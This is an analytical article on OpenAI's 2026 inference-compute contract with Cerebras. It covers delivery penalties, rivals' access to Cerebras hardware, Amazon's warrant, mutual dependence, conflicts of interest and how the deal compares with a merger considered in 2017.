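Under the agreement, if a block arrives late, OpenAI's rental period for it shrinks by the length of the delay, so Cerebras loses revenue. If the delay lasts long enough, either company can cancel the part that Cerebras has not delivered. Both rules apply only after certain dates, which Cerebras removed from the published text. A cancellation would free Cerebras to offer its future production to others, possibly including OpenAI's rivals.

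By early December 2026, Cerebras had not announced whether it would meet the first deadline. Feldman said in November that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of Ultrafast, which confirms the shortage but doesn't show that the company is behind schedule.

### What rivals can use instead

Most companies can still use Cerebras hardware. Cerebras's own cloud sells access by the token or reserves machines for one customer, who can run an open model or a private one. Customers can also use the service through Amazon's and Microsoft's marketplaces and several smaller platforms. Oracle and Microsoft have also made deals with Cerebras. A start-up that competes with ChatGPT in one area can therefore run an open model on Cerebras hardware and offer very fast answers, as long as machines are available.

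Amazon also negotiated special terms in a preliminary agreement of March 2026, which includes a first lease of several years, minimum amounts of capacity and an exclusivity clause whose scope Cerebras has not disclosed. If Amazon buys far more than the first lease covers, it receives a warrant for 2.7 million shares at $100 each. At the offering price, that warrant would be worth about $230 million, less than 4 percent of the value of OpenAI's. Amazon's minimum capacity takes up part of what Cerebras can build, so smaller customers come after both OpenAI and Amazon.

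Occasional access would not be enough for a leading lab. It would want thousands of machines for its own model, and it would have to entrust that model to a supplier in which OpenAI may own a large stake. Cerebras states in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) that OpenAI will design future models to suit Cerebras chips, and that Cerebras will use OpenAI's advice in designing future hardware. Even if a rival could rent the same machines, they might suit OpenAI's models better.

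A rival lab can offer fast answers without Cerebras in several ways. It can serve fewer users at once on each GPU, as Anthropic appears to do for its fast mode, although Anthropic has not explained the method. It can also buy Nvidia's Groq racks, and Google can adapt future TPUs to this work.

OpenAI seems to lead in speed for now. In August, Ultrafast was about five times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8, though only selected customers could use it. If the later Ultrafast service ran on Nvidia GPUs, as SemiAnalysis reported, other labs can buy the hardware for a similar service.

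### Who depends on whom

Cerebras depends heavily on OpenAI. Even at its lower limit of $20 billion, OpenAI's contract makes up about three-quarters of Cerebras's $26.1 billion backlog. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) presented the deal as a way for Cerebras to rely less on G42. The deal does reduce that reliance, but mostly by making OpenAI the dominant customer instead.

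Cerebras's long data centre leases add to the risk, because it usually can't end them early without paying heavy penalties. If OpenAI stops renting a block after three or four years, Cerebras could be left with buildings and ageing machines that it has to offer to other customers at short notice.

OpenAI depends on Cerebras only for some of its fastest services. It could move these to GPUs, though users might have to wait longer or pay more. If the agreement ends, Cerebras must keep the service running for a transition period, unless OpenAI is to blame.

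A joint committee decides on data centres, capacity, engineering and fees, and the companies must take disputes to it before starting legal action. They also regularly exchange information about product plans and supply problems. OpenAI therefore learns much more about Cerebras's plans than an ordinary customer would.

As a customer, OpenAI wants low prices, but the warrant also makes it a potential shareholder that gains when Cerebras earns more. Its interest in low prices is much stronger. If OpenAI paid an extra $1 billion and eventually owned 13 percent of Cerebras, its share of that money would be only $130 million. The warrant has more influence on which supplier OpenAI chooses than on the price it pays, because OpenAI loses some of the shares if it gives too much of its future business to other suppliers.

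Some of the money OpenAI puts into Cerebras also comes back to OpenAI. OpenAI lends Cerebras money to build machines, then pays to use them. The orders help Cerebras's share price and increase the value of OpenAI's warrant. This arrangement can make sense for a supplier that needs money to grow, but it makes OpenAI's orders weaker evidence of how good the chips are. An outside investor can't easily tell how much OpenAI would have ordered without the shares.

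OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have both owned Cerebras shares, so they could gain personally from orders that OpenAI pays for. The warrant doesn't remove this conflict, because the shares it covers would belong to OpenAI. The usual safeguard would be for directors without Cerebras shares to approve the contract. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, signed it, but her signature doesn't show who made the decision.

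### The 2017 plan and the 2026 contract

The contract differs in almost every respect from the merger that OpenAI's leaders considered in 2017.

| | 2017 plan | Contract in force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training large models faster than Google could | Running finished models for users |
| Exclusivity | No access for competitors | Ban on certain dealings with named competitors, until an undisclosed date |
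| Control | A merger with Cerebras | A joint committee and a warrant for non-voting shares |
| Size | Enough to put OpenAI far ahead of Google | About 3 percent of OpenAI's announced chip capacity |

The contract defines the service as running inference workloads for OpenAI, although its introduction mentions that Cerebras machines can also train models. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said the purpose was faster responses. The companies also agreed to negotiate a possible purchase of machines by February 2026, and any machines OpenAI bought would count towards the 750 megawatts. Owning them might give OpenAI more freedom to use them for training, but neither company has announced such a plan.

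In 2017 OpenAI needed exclusivity because Google could outspend it. In 2026 OpenAI has enough money to reserve years of Cerebras's production, so a partial ban may be enough. Google also needs Cerebras less than OpenAI expected in 2017, because Google's own TPUs have become a major product.

OpenAI has little formal control over Cerebras. Its warrant is for non-voting shares. Even if OpenAI exchanged all of them for ordinary voting shares, it would have about 1 percent of the votes, because the founders and early investors hold shares with 20 votes each.

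OpenAI can't choose who owns Cerebras, but it has some protection if another company tries to buy it. The ban on serving named competitors would still apply after a takeover, and certain buyers would have to sign an additional agreement with OpenAI. If the buyer were one of the named competitors and the exclusivity period had not ended, OpenAI could cancel the contract. A rival lab that bought Cerebras could therefore lose most of the company's order backlog, which makes a takeover much less attractive.

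The order is also small compared with OpenAI's other plans. OpenAI has announced 10 gigawatts of its own chips with Broadcom, and The Slop, a news site that cites CNBC, lists another 10 gigawatts from Nvidia and 6 from AMD. Cerebras's 750 megawatts would be 2.8 percent of the combined 26.75 gigawatts. The Nvidia agreement was still preliminary in January 2026, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Compute Agreement With Cerebras Systems* (2026). Without Nvidia's 10 gigawatts, Cerebras's share would be 4.5 percent.

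Comparing arithmetic speed gives a similar result. At the estimated dense rate, 30,000 CS-3s would match about 470,000 H100s, or 28 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But Cerebras won't deliver the last of them until 2028. If OpenAI's total tripled every year until then, the whole order would be about 1 percent of it. This comparison understates the wafers' usefulness for generating text, but it is a fair measure of what they could add to training, the use OpenAI had in mind in 2017.
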